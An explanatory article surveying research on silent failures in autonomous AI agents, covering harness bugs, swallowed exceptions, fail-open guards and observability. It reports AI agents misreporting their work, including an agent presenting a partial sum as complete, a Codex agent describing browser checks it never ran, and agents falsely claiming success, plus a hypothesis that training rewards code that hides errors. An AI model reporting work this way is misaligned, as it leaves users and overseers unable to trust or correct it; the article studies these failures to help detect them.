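# Silent failures and weak observability in long-running autonomous AI agents

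## What is a silent failure in an autonomous agent?

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until its task ends. A silent failure is a failure that never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Sometimes a component raises an error that gets lost on its way to the person, and sometimes no component raises an error at all. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to total the revenue in a set of records, but a deliberately broken tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported the sum of those rows, $32,000, as the revenue "across all rows". The true total was $48,750, and nothing in the answer distinguished it from a correct one.

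### The agent loop

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model interacting with a harness, the ordinary code around the model that prepares its input, runs its tools and controls the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a text called the context. At each step, the model has no information about the task beyond what the context contains. It replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds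 of times in one turn. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the harness replaces the context with a shorter substitute when it grows too long, which is called compaction.

The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. This doesn't guarantee that the task succeeded, because the turn ends even if the message wrongly reports success.

A person can see what the loop did through a log or an interface. The harness and the tools write events to the log, usually a file that nobody opens until something goes wrong. Most users look only at the interface, which may be a terminal window, a chat app or a dashboard, and which shows only part of what happened.

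### The path of one error

Ordinary software signals failure mainly through exceptions, exit codes and HTTP status codes. Inside a program, a function (a named piece of code) that cannot do its job can raise an exception, an object that describes the problem. Normal execution stops at that line, and the computer searches back through the chain of functions that led there until it finds one with code to handle the problem. If it finds none, the program ends with an error message.

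An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success and any other number means some kind of failure. An HTTP status code is the three-digit number at the start of a web server's reply. For example, 200 means success, 401 means missing credentials, and 503 means the service is unavailable. These codes are separate from the content they accompany and may not match it, as when a server sends a 200 with the wrong data.

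Take an agent that files a shop's orders in a database every night, and suppose that the database server answers one request with a 503. The function that sends the order turns the 503 into an exception. A few lines in the tool's code are enough to lose it:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        send_to_database(order)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("save failed")
    return "ok"
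```

The line under `try` attempts the save. If it raises an exception, the program jumps to the line under `except`, writes a warning to the log and then returns "ok" as though the save had worked. The version that reports the error is shorter:

```python
def save_order(order):
    send_to_database(order)
    return "ok"
```

Here the exception ends the function before it reaches "ok" and passes to the calling code, which can then try again or pass the failure on.

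Programmers call the first version error hiding, or exception swallowing, when the code continues without handling the error or reporting it to the rest of the program. They consider it an anti-pattern, a common habit that tends to cause trouble. The reasons for it are understandable. A programmer in the middle of a large change adds a temporary handler and forgets it, or a component must not crash the larger program it runs in. The second reason applies to agent harnesses, since one broken tool should not destroy hours of work.

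Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, uses a similar pair of functions and describes the one that hides the failure as typical of AI-written code. A rule-based scanner found 0.435 serious patterns of this general kind per file in 955 files attributed to AI, compared with 0.242 in 955 human-written files. The scanner flags suspicious structure, and Parris accepts that some of what it flags is intentional. Parris suspects that the difference comes from training, because human raters penalize a crash more than a quietly degraded result, but the file comparison does not test that explanation.

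Even if the exception survives the tool, the next layer of code may wrap it in a vaguer error and drop the reason. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, traced one alert that lost its cause over three such steps. The harness then has to put the error into the context and keep it there, and harnesses do lose material at this point. Chen and colleagues describe a bug in Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, in which the model returned an empty reply and the harness dropped the user's latest prompt and carried on. In a Codex case, the agent had edited several files of a Java project when compaction replaced the long context with a summary that omitted the edits. The agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user, without any crash or warning. A summary could omit a database error from early in the night in the same way.

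Even if the 503 is still in the context at the end, the model's closing message may leave it out or include things that never happened. In another Codex case from Chen and colleagues, the agent said it had started the development server, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and observed the request. The user had never granted access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

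The log may still contain the 503 error among thousands of other lines, and the interface may show a green tick because the turn ended normally. The shop's owner learns of the missing order only if at least one route from the server to the owner's screen preserves the error at every step.

### Silent to whom?

Whether a failure is silent depends on the observer. In the first version of `save_order`, a technician who opens the log finds a warning, while the model gets "ok" and the owner gets a message based on that "ok". With the invented browser checks, even the log contains no error. The tool calls are missing from it, but only someone who compares the log with the message will notice.

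Researchers define a silent failure relative to different observers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines it as a tool response that has a success status but whose content does not answer the request. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) requires that the call appear successful, that the returned information be insufficient for the task, and that nothing adequately disclose the limitation to the user or agent downstream. In its example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". Wu counts any failure whose signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on, even if the signal is recorded in a file.

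These choices affect what gets counted. A 503 response that enters the agent's context but is missing from its final message is a silent failure under Wu's definition, but not under that of Dip and colleagues, because the response carried an error. Wu's definition is best suited to questions of supervision, since a person can intervene only on what reaches them. Rates from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

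Models also don't reliably notice problems, even in text in their own context. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models across 24 tasks. "Loud" faults returned an explicit error, and "quiet" ones returned a plausible value with wrong content. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% with a quiet one. The second figure somewhat overstates their ability to detect quiet faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tools had worked. A model will therefore usually react to an explicit error message, but it is much less likely to react when the error is only in the content.

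Cloud engineers faced the same problem before there were agents. In 2017, Huang and colleagues described gray failure, in which a component works badly while the systems monitoring it report that it is healthy. They called the underlying condition differential observability: different parts of a system have different information about whether it is failing. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that answers every routine check, including a health check with HTTP status 200, although one processor core is faulty or its memory is overloaded. The application running on the server gets disastrously slow responses, but the monitoring system still lists the machine as healthy.

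*MeshHeal* (2026) applies the idea to networks of language-model agents. An agent in gray failure stays available and returns well-formed replies, but it performs worse than usual on some tasks. A check that tests only whether the agent responds will miss the failure. Unlike a slow server, an agent can also turn an error into coherent false output, which Wu calls "fail-plausible". According to *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the observer gets too little signal in a gray failure and a false signal in a fail-plausible one.

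### Observability, logs, metrics and traces

Observability is how well someone outside a system can infer its internal state from the data it emits. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting such data, describes it as the ability to ask questions about a system without knowing its inner workings. Those questions should include ones its builders did not foresee. This data is mostly logs, metrics and traces.

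A log is a series of timestamped messages that components write as they run. A single message often lacks context, so "save failed" may not show which order or run it concerns.

A metric is a numerical summary over a period of time, such as the share of requests that failed in the last hour. It can show that something changed across many requests, but not what happened in any one of them.

A trace is the linked record of one request, or one agent run, as it passes through a system's components. It consists of spans, which each record one timed piece of work, such as a model call or a tool call, along with details such as a status code.

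How much these would help the shop's owner depends on where the measurement happens. An error rate computed from the tool's return values counts the lost order as a success, because the tool returned "ok". A trace with one span for the tool call also shows a success, but a trace with a further span for the web request inside that call shows the 503. In the revenue example from Kaynar and colleagues, however, every status in the trace could be normal, and only a comparison with the full set of rows would expose the mistake. OpenTelemetry similarly distinguishes being up from being reliable, with the example of a shop's website that runs without interruption but fails to add the black shoes a customer chose to the cart.

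### Long unattended runs

Someone reading each step of an agent's work can catch a strange result as it appears, but nobody is reading during an overnight run, and the agent seldom prompts anyone to look. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents with real users, found that agents such as Claude Code stop to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

Later steps also build on earlier ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agents never saw the results. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests and 51% of whole chains.

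Those two numbers alone do not show that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because twenty independent requests with a 95% chance of success each would all succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). The measured rate is higher partly because a chain counts as complete if the final code passes, even if something broke along the way and a later step repaired it. When Cuadron and Gupta also required every request to pass at its own step and no working test ever to break, the rate was 39%. Stronger evidence is that a request that starts from broken code fails about twice as often as one that starts from clean code, and 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the human developers' code. Agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed. Telling them only that verification had failed, with one chance at repair after each failed request,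 raised the completion of chains from 51% to 59%, so they were able to fix some of their mistakes once they knew something was wrong.

An agent's actions may be hard to undo. Kraishan writes that an agent with tools "books, transfers, writes, and deletes", and the tool calls that Bolin describes change files on the user's machine while the loop is still running. If an agent acts on a wrong figure over a weekend, a person who discovers the error on Monday can correct the figure in a minute, but finding every booking, payment and deletion that resulted from it takes longer, and some will be impossible to undo.

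## How common are silent failures, how long do they last, and who notices them?

Figures from working systems cover only the silent failures that somebody eventually found. In the two most detailed studies, Wu followed a single agent system for eight weeks and investigated each incident in depth, while Chen and colleagues sorted through thousands of reports from users of four agent projects.

### Counts from working systems

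Wu, an independent researcher, built and operates a personal assistant that runs on one Mac and exchanges messages with its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as compiling an evening digest. By June 2026, three months after it went live, it had 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and 827 checks of whether the system followed its declared rules.

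The study includes all 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026 in which a failure reached the live system, every automated indicator stayed green for some time despite it, and Wu completed a full written analysis of the cause. Some incidents contained several separate losses of an error signal, and Wu counted at least 28 losses in all. New losses kept appearing at a roughly constant rate while Wu added defenses, though never twice in the same form.

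Wu first sorted the incidents by the job that had failed, then gave that up because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated jobs. The final classification has five classes:

| Class | How the failure escapes notice | Incidents | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirk | Correct code meets an operating system or app that behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks |
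| B. Design-assumption mismatch | Code and tests share a false assumption, for example about where a file is | 4 | Days |
| C. Error swallowing and dilution | A layer of code discards the error or strips out its cause | 5 | Hours to days |
| D. Chained hallucination and fabrication | The model turns corrupted context into confident false output | 4 | Hours to days |
| E. Operational omission and forensic blind spot | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked and its empty result looks normal | 8 | Up to 60 days |

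Twenty-two incidents in 55 days is one every two and a half days, which is a lot for one person's assistant. Wu doesn't report the number of job runs, so the failure rate is unknown. Wu also doesn't report the number of ordinary crashes, which never received a written analysis, so the share of failures that were silent is unknown too. The system's two operators, Wu and Anthropic's model Claude, classified the incidents themselves, and Claude had helped build the system and write the analyses. Nobody independent checked the classification, and Wu accepts that other observers might disagree about whether two or three of the cases were silent.

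Chen and colleagues covered more systems in less detail. They started from all 32,373 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) that users had filed by April 2026 on the public GitHub pages of Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. Codex and Gemini-CLI are finished agents that people run in a terminal, while LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks that programmers use to build their own agents.

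Keyword filters reduced the issues to 18,161 bugs, and then to 11,288 whose steps for reproducing the problem included a call to a model. Of these, 3,037 had enough discussion, or a link to a proposed code change, for the researchers to analyze. Two of the researchers read them and kept 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way and the harness handled that response badly. They then recorded what the user had seen:

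| Project | Silent error | Crash | Visible error message | Retry loop | Hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 56 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 82 |
| Gemini-CLI | 33 | 23 | 14 | 18 | 2 | 90 |
| LangChain | 5 | 37 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| CrewAI | 14 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| All | 108 | 71 | 34 | 33 | 9 | 255 |

In a silent error, the agent seems to run normally but produces a wrong result, with no exception, warning or loop to alert the user. Silent errors were the most common symptom, at 42% of the 255 bugs. That share may not hold for all agent bugs, because the researchers did not sort the other 2,782 discussed issues by symptom.

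The share ranges from 68% in Codex to 11% in LangChain. The selection rules may explain some of this gap, because a LangChain issue needed both a linked code change and at least three commenters besides its author, while a Codex issue needed only one of these. The rest of the gap depends largely on how each harness handles an unexpected response.

### Why the same model behavior crashes one agent and passes silently in another

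After each model reply, the harness has to determine the model's next action. Some harnesses expect a fixed template, with a label such as "Action:" before the tool name. If the model answers in conversational prose instead, a strict parser (the code that extracts the action) finds no label and raises an exception, which can end the session. A more permissive harness may accept the same prose as a finished answer and end the turn as though the work were done.

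Chen and colleagues found 49 bugs in which the model's reply did not fit the template. In LangChain, 18 of the 23 bugs caused crashes because its parsers raise an exception. All seven in Codex were silent. CrewAI had eight silent errors, three crashes, four visible error messages and one retry loop, because different layers of its code catch the mismatch in different cases.

The effects of tool calls with unexpected argument values, such as a missing name or text in the wrong format, also depend on the harness. LangChain often lets the resulting exception propagate, and 11 of its 12 cases were crashes. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, and in 13 of its 29 cases the model got stuck repeating a failed action. CrewAI often displays the raw error as the tool's output, which happened in five of its seven cases. Across the four projects, only nine of these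 62 bugs were silent.

A change to the harness can also make a silent failure visible. After a fix to the bug that made it drop prompts, Gemini-CLI retries the request when it gets an empty reply and displays an error if every attempt fails.

Better exception handling would still leave about two-thirds of the silent errors (72 of 108) untouched, because they come from replies that break no rule the harness enforces. The error was silent in 54 of the 67 cases where the model ignored an instruction but returned a well-formed reply, and in 18 of the 20 where it made a false statement about what it had seen or done. Catching these 72 errors would require comparing the model's reply with the instructions, the record of tool calls or the files themselves.

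### How the sample and the definition change the rate

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 bugs that developers had fixed in five frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI. Crashes and other explicit errors made up 54%, and unexpected output 10%. For CrewAI alone, unexpected output accounted for three of 77 bugs, whereas Chen and colleagues classed 14 of 36 as silent. The categories do not match exactly, but the difference is probably due mainly to sampling. Zhang and colleagues required a confirmed fix in the framework's own code and left out cases where the code worked as intended but the model failed at the task. Chen and colleagues included only bugs that depended on the model's response, whether or not anyone had fixed them.

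In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) use "silent failure" to mean code that passes its tests but is insecure. They gave 150 Python tasks to each of seven agent frameworks. In some tasks, the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in others they had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output.

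Code that passed the available tests then went through two security screens: a scanner that looks for dangerous patterns without running the program, and a score that rises when user input can reach a risky operation. The screens flagged 252 results, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 82 of these the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 52 it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it had added a protection that an attacker could get around. One program built a system command from user input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the input but left the dangerous call in place. The code still passed the tests because they contained only harmless inputs.

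The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but this is a poor estimate of the rate for agents in use today. Every run used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose many of the tasks to explore patterns they had already seen rather than to represent ordinary work. The figure may also be too low for the sample itself, since reviewers never saw flaws that both screens missed. No error message was lost in these cases, because the tests produced none. The result is most relevant to operators who treat a passing test suite as proof that unattended work is sound.

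*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures false claims of success by comparing an agent's closing message with the actual state of the apps it was supposed to change. On AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The percentage covers only failed tasks, so an agent that rarely fails could have the same percentage but mislead its user only occasionally.

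### How long failures stay silent

Wu gives a range of 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest of these incidents, every reply was lost on its way to the user, and in the longest, backups to an external disk kept failing. This range and those in the table are approximate. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage, a fabricated weekly review that passed casual inspection for weeks, and a group of monitoring checks that tested nothing for months.

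According to Wu, how long a failure went unnoticed depended on where it occurred rather than on how complicated the code was. A test or the next run quickly exposed mistakes in ordinary code. Failures went unnoticed longest where no test runs, such as in the operating system's permissions, in the step between finishing a job and scheduling it, and in the tools that monitor other tools. Wu's explanation is plausible, but it rests on 22 incidents that the operators classified themselves. In the operators' experience, detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

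The longest silent failures probably last more than 60 days. The sample excludes failures that were still silent when the study ended, which may include the longest ones. The system was also only about three months old, so the study could not have recorded a failure that stayed silent for longer than that.

A commercial product with far more users had a silent failure of similar length. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the harness of its coding agent on March 26, 2026. The harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning at every later turn in that session. The agent kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

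The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on April 10, after 15 days. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by sending in specific examples.

### Who notices

In Wu's study, too, people discovered most of the silent failures (about 70%). They read what the system had sent and made remarks such as "this digest looks shallow" or "didn't receive yesterday's analysis". Wu later reserved 30 minutes a week for reading the output, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more this way than the automated checks did.

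Unit tests found almost none of the failures, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents. A bug that a test catches before release never becomes a silent incident, so the study can't show how many failures the 4,286 tests prevented. The 70% figure is also rough. Wu gives no percentages for the other ways the failures were found, apart from the near-zero for tests, and suggests that the operator may have been unusually attentive. With a less attentive operator, some of the failures would probably have lasted longer.

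Earlier data from Microsoft, a much larger operation, also show people reporting incidents that monitors did not. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Many of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Incidents that people reported also took longer to resolve, partly because a monitor's alert often comes with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide.

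These incidents concern the hosting of models rather than agents, and they include obvious outages as well as silent failures. The 38.3% is therefore not directly comparable with Wu's 70%. Wu excluded any failure that an automated indicator caught at once, which raises the share found by people.

The agent itself, or a second agent that reviews its work, may also notice a failure. Agents in Kraishan's experiment often missed plausible wrong values, though they reacted about equally often to a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. Some of the frameworks that Bai and colleagues tested used a model as a reviewer, and it rarely flagged the security flaw in the confirmed cases. Those cases include only flaws that survived to the end of the run, so they can't be used to count the flaws that reviewers caught and corrected earlier.

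Issue trackers depend even more on somebody noticing the failure. A crash interrupts the user and supplies an error message to paste into a report. Users often had to compare the agent's answer with the tool log, the changed files or a long conversation before they could report one of the silent errors that Chen and colleagues collected. Chen and colleagues also kept only reports that had attracted other commenters or a proposed fix, and the most discussed issue was a LangChain crash with 81 comments. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, argues that silent failures are underrepresented in trackers and incident reports because most deployments have no means of detecting them. One of its examples, a timing bug, was found only because a stress test happened to measure how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona. The true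 share of silent errors among bugs of this kind is therefore probably higher than the 42% in Chen and colleagues' sample.

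## How does an error get lost before it reaches a person?

An error usually passes through several layers of code between the component that fails and the screen a person reads. Any layer can discard the error, replace it with a default value or remove its explanation, and the programmer who wrote that layer may have had a good reason.

### Catch and continue

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at IBM that extracts short lessons from an agent's past tasks and supplies them to the agent in later ones. The researchers tested it by running agents on a benchmark with the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, set to zero. One newer model does not allow that value, so its server rejected every request with HTTP 400, the code for an invalid request.

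The harness caught the error and continued the run. Every task ended after exactly one model call and counted as a failure, and the run finished with a log that looked normal. The model had never attempted a task, but anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that it could not do them.

The same project lost work in several other ways. When the team asked a model to merge hundreds of lessons in a single call, the model ran out of room and returned truncated structured data. Hours-long evaluations failed whenever the company's network went idle. In CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant, one code path never called the function that saves new lessons, and this omission raised no error.

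That last bug also distorted a research result. A 50-task evaluation of memory in CUGA had found no statistically significant effect, but the team later discovered that the memory had not grown past its initial contents during the test, so the evaluation had not tested a memory that learned. After the repair, an agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash completed 93.2% of tasks with memory and 87.8% without it, averaged over two runs each. The first evaluation might have found no significant effect even if the memory had worked, because the gains with another model, GPT-4.1, were within the noise.

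Jayaram and colleagues write that these operational failures took up more calendar time than any research question. Their runs now stop visibly on any exception within a task. They also require a minimum number of model calls per task, monitor the progress of long runs and check that the memory grows. A minimum of two calls would have exposed the temperature error on the first task.

### Silent fallback

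A fallback is a substitute that code uses when its first choice is unavailable. One component of Wu's assistant searched three locations for a registry file, but the deployment process had put the file in a fourth. The component fell back to a mode without filtering and stayed in it for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry. A related feature, which should have recorded health scores for other parts of the system to use, never ran.

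The unit tests passed throughout because their author had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption about the location. The error was also hard to notice in the output, since an unfiltered message still arrives on time and looks much like the usual one. A recipient may at least ask about a message that never arrives.

### Dilution

Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". An intermediate server sends a 502 when it gets an invalid response from the server behind it, so a person reading the code can tell that something failed further upstream, but not what.

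The assistant's main model provider had been failing, and a circuit breaker (code that stops sending requests to a failing service for a while) had diverted requests to a fallback provider. Daytime jobs had then used up the fallback provider's free quota. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but three layers of the assistant's own code removed it:

| Layer | What it received | What it passed on |
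|---|---|---|
| Adapter, which translates requests for each provider | The provider's reply, with the cause in its body | A 502 error with the reply wrapped inside |
| Proxy, which filters and repairs requests | The 502 error and its body | The error's short text, because it never read the body |
| Client, the job that needed the digest | The remainder | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

The alert reached its owner promptly, but it showed only the 502, so the owner could do little except try again. Had they known about the quota, they could have moved the daytime jobs or paid for more capacity. Wu therefore counts the case as a silent failure. Losing this detail can do further damage in an agent system, because the vague error may next be passed into another model's prompt.

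### Fail-open guards

A guard is a check that runs before some piece of work. If the guard itself breaks, a fail-open design lets the work proceed and a fail-closed design stops it. Programmers often choose fail-open for a new check, so that a bug in the check cannot stop a job that was running well. In outline, such a guard looks like this:

```python
try:
    if os.environ.get("STRICT") == "1":
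        validate(order)
except Exception:
    pass  # a broken check must not stop the job
```

The second line reads a setting from the operating system, which in Python requires `import os` earlier in the file. Without that import, Python raises an exception called a NameError, the last line discards the exception, and `validate` never runs.

In Wu's system, an automated tool introduced this fault into eight job scripts at once. It added code to read such a setting but left out the import each time. The guards skipped the new validation in all eight scripts, while every test passed. The syntax check also passed, because it covered the shell scripts but not the Python code embedded in them. Wu had fixed the same mistake in a single script two days earlier. After the second occurrence, he had a scanner search the whole code base for missing imports. None of the error patterns he built scanners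 for had recurred by the end of the study, although for some of them that was only weeks later.

Code that adds up results can also fail open. A daily audit of the same system counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the audit didn't count them and printed "all invariants hold" even though a set of checks was broken.

### Corrupted state in gateways

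In most of the cases so far, some component detected a problem. The two silent entries in the *Failure Atlas* catalog (Pandey and Singh, 2026) begin without any error. Both concern gateways, servers that pass requests from an application to several model providers.

The first involves streaming, in which a model's reply arrives in small chunks. If the model requests several tool calls at once, each chunk carries an index number that identifies the call it belongs to. A bug in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, gave every call the index 0 when the reply came from Ollama, a program for running models locally. The receiving application joined the arguments of separate calls into one string, such as `{"path": "a.rs"}{"path": "b.rs"}`, and stored it in the conversation history. This string is not valid JSON, but an error appeared only on the next turn, when the application sent the history back,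 and developers looked for the fault in the network. LiteLLM's maintainers have since fixed the bug.

The second is a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. A test gateway kept the histories of all conversations in one shared store. For each request, it read a history, added the new turn, waited for the model and wrote the history back. During the wait, another request could change the store, so turns vanished and fragments of one conversation ended up in another. The rate at which the gateway preserved continuity fell from almost perfect with five simultaneous sessions to about 28% with 100, but every request still returned HTTP 200, the status code for success. Giving each conversation its own copy of the history fixed this.

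Pandey and Singh found the race in their own test software, with a simulated provider, and their catalog has only five entries. Their work shows that these failures can happen and explains how, but it doesn't indicate how often they occur in commercial gateways.

### The same problem before agents

Mishandled errors have a longer history in distributed systems, which run on many machines and must keep working when some of them fail. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the software had correctly signaled a non-fatal error, and faulty handling of that error led to the catastrophe. Faulty handling contributed to only 25% of the less serious failures.

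A quarter of the catastrophic failures came from code that ignored the error or only logged it. One of them destroyed data in HBase, a database that splits a section of a table when the section grows too large. HBase removed the old section from its index and then tried to create the new ones. When an unreliable file system caused an exception at that point, the handler logged "split failed" and continued, even though the old section was gone from the index and its replacements did not exist. The developers fixed the bug by retrying the split.

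Developers had logged the ignored errors in every case but one. But the entries were hard to find because the median failure printed 824 log messages, even when the researchers reproduced it with the smallest workload that would trigger it. In another 23% of the catastrophic failures, any test that executed the error handler would have exposed the mistake in it.

These percentages come from failures that users reported, so they exclude errors that the same systems handled correctly. They support the narrower conclusion that when a system built to survive faults fails completely, the error-handling code is a good place to look.

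### Does AI-written code hide errors more often?

The serious patterns that Parris scanned for were 1.8 times as common in AI-attributed files as in an equal number of human-written ones. The excess appeared in all three programming languages he examined, and was largest relative to human code in Python, at 0.293 per file against 0.129. It did not extend to every kind of pattern:

| Check | Findings in AI-attributed files | Findings in human files |
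|---|---|---|
| Exceptions suppressed | 263 | 185 |
| Safety relaxed in test environments | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks without supervision | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output presented with full confidence | 43 | 45 |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur "nothing found" and "failed" | 30 | 32 |

The result is therefore mainly about exception handling. Human programmers did worse on background tasks, and the last three checks came out nearly level.

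Even the exception-handling result has weaknesses. The scanner assigns severity by rule, without evidence that a flagged line caused harm. Parris matched the two groups by language and file size and limited the number of files from any one project, but he did not match them by purpose. Code that handles web requests needs to catch exceptions more often than a mathematics library does, so a gap could arise just because people give agents more web work. The size of the gap also depends on the sample. In his earlier pilot, with 300 files in each group, the overall ratio was 1.3 and Python showed no difference between the groups.

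The "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" is that training on human ratings favors code that hides its failures. It assumes that evaluators often run a program only briefly under simple conditions, so one that catches an exception and returns something may pass. *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about automated rewards. Its example is a function that catches a database error and returns 0 "so as not to break things", which makes the function more likely to pass the tests.

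Experienced programmers have noticed the habit too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" and asked for better rewards. *The Coming Loop* (2026), a link-blog post, quotes an essay that finds the same tendency in newer models. According to the essay, these models add a local defense wherever they see a failure, when the better fix is often to make malformed data impossible to write.

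Parris leaves a direct test of the training explanation to future work. It would give a model the same programming tasks before and after its training on human feedback. He also had a language model review some of the code that his scanner had flagged. The model passed one file on all seven checks that the scanner had marked as failed, and another file on all eight. Parris attributes this to the same suppression of failure. But this interpretation depends on the scanner being correct, and the model may have been right about some of the disputed code.

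If agents write faulty error handlers, their tests are unlikely to reveal it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the code that agents add in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. In Python, tests did not run 81% of the 1,356 lines in exception-handling blocks. The figure for Java was 86%, though from only 43 lines. Tests covered ordinary code better, especially in Java, where they missed 16% of assignments, compared with 63% in Python. Simply running the handlers would have caught nearly a quarter of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

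Coding agents differ from people more clearly in how they log normal progress than in how they log errors. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh et al., 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 projects. In 58.4% of the projects with any changes to logging, agents changed it in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. But in about half of the projects, agents and people were similar in their use of error-level messages, and the same was true of how they placed log lines in exception-handling blocks. People logged more inside loops in about a third of projects, and more often wrote messages such as "operation completed". Without those messages, an operator reading a quiet log has more trouble telling whether a job finished or stopped partway.

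A log line also doesn't show whether the code passed the error on. The version of `save_order` that logs a warning and then returns "ok" would count as normal logging in this study.

Instructions made little difference. Ouatiti and colleagues could see a task description or a file of project instructions for 1,308 agent pull requests, 61 of which came with a request about logging. Agents followed five of the 15 requests in task descriptions, which matches the paper's headline figure that agents disregarded such requests 67% of the time. Agents also followed only three of 36 requests in project files to add logging, but they may not have seen those files. The samples are small, and the models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old. People made 72.5% of the later changes to agents' logging, compared with 99.5% in human pull requests, so agents took over some of the upkeep.

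*Safe by Accident* (2026) provides more recent, encouraging evidence on a related skill: writing programs that leave correct data behind when they crash halfway and run again. Across 9,100 model-written solutions to 24 tasks, asking for crash safety helped every model, and strong models repaired almost all of the unsafe code. Some programs had seemed safe only because of their environment. For example, Python's database library by default doesn't save changes permanently until the program confirms them, so a half-finished refund disappears after a crash even if the programmer never considered crashes. Crash safety is not the same as reporting errors truthfully, but the result suggests that strong models can write much more careful code than they do unprompted.

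### When to stop and when to carry on

A program that stopped at every error would be unusable. Eight percent of the catastrophic failures in the sample of Yuan and colleagues occurred because code shut down a whole cluster of machines over an error the cluster could have tolerated. In one case, programmers wanted a storage machine to shut down if its software version was wrong, but their handler caught every kind of exception, so a brief fault in the central server shut down all the storage machines.

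Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced service when something goes wrong, and fail-fast means stopping at the first sign of a problem. The choice between them depends largely on the kind of error. Even a correct program will encounter outages, exhausted quotas and malformed input, so it needs a plan for them. A missing import or a forbidden temperature setting is a mistake in the program itself and will cause the same failure every time until somebody fixes it, so continuing only delays its discovery. The IBM harness and Wu's guards both treated a mistake in the program as a temporary fault.

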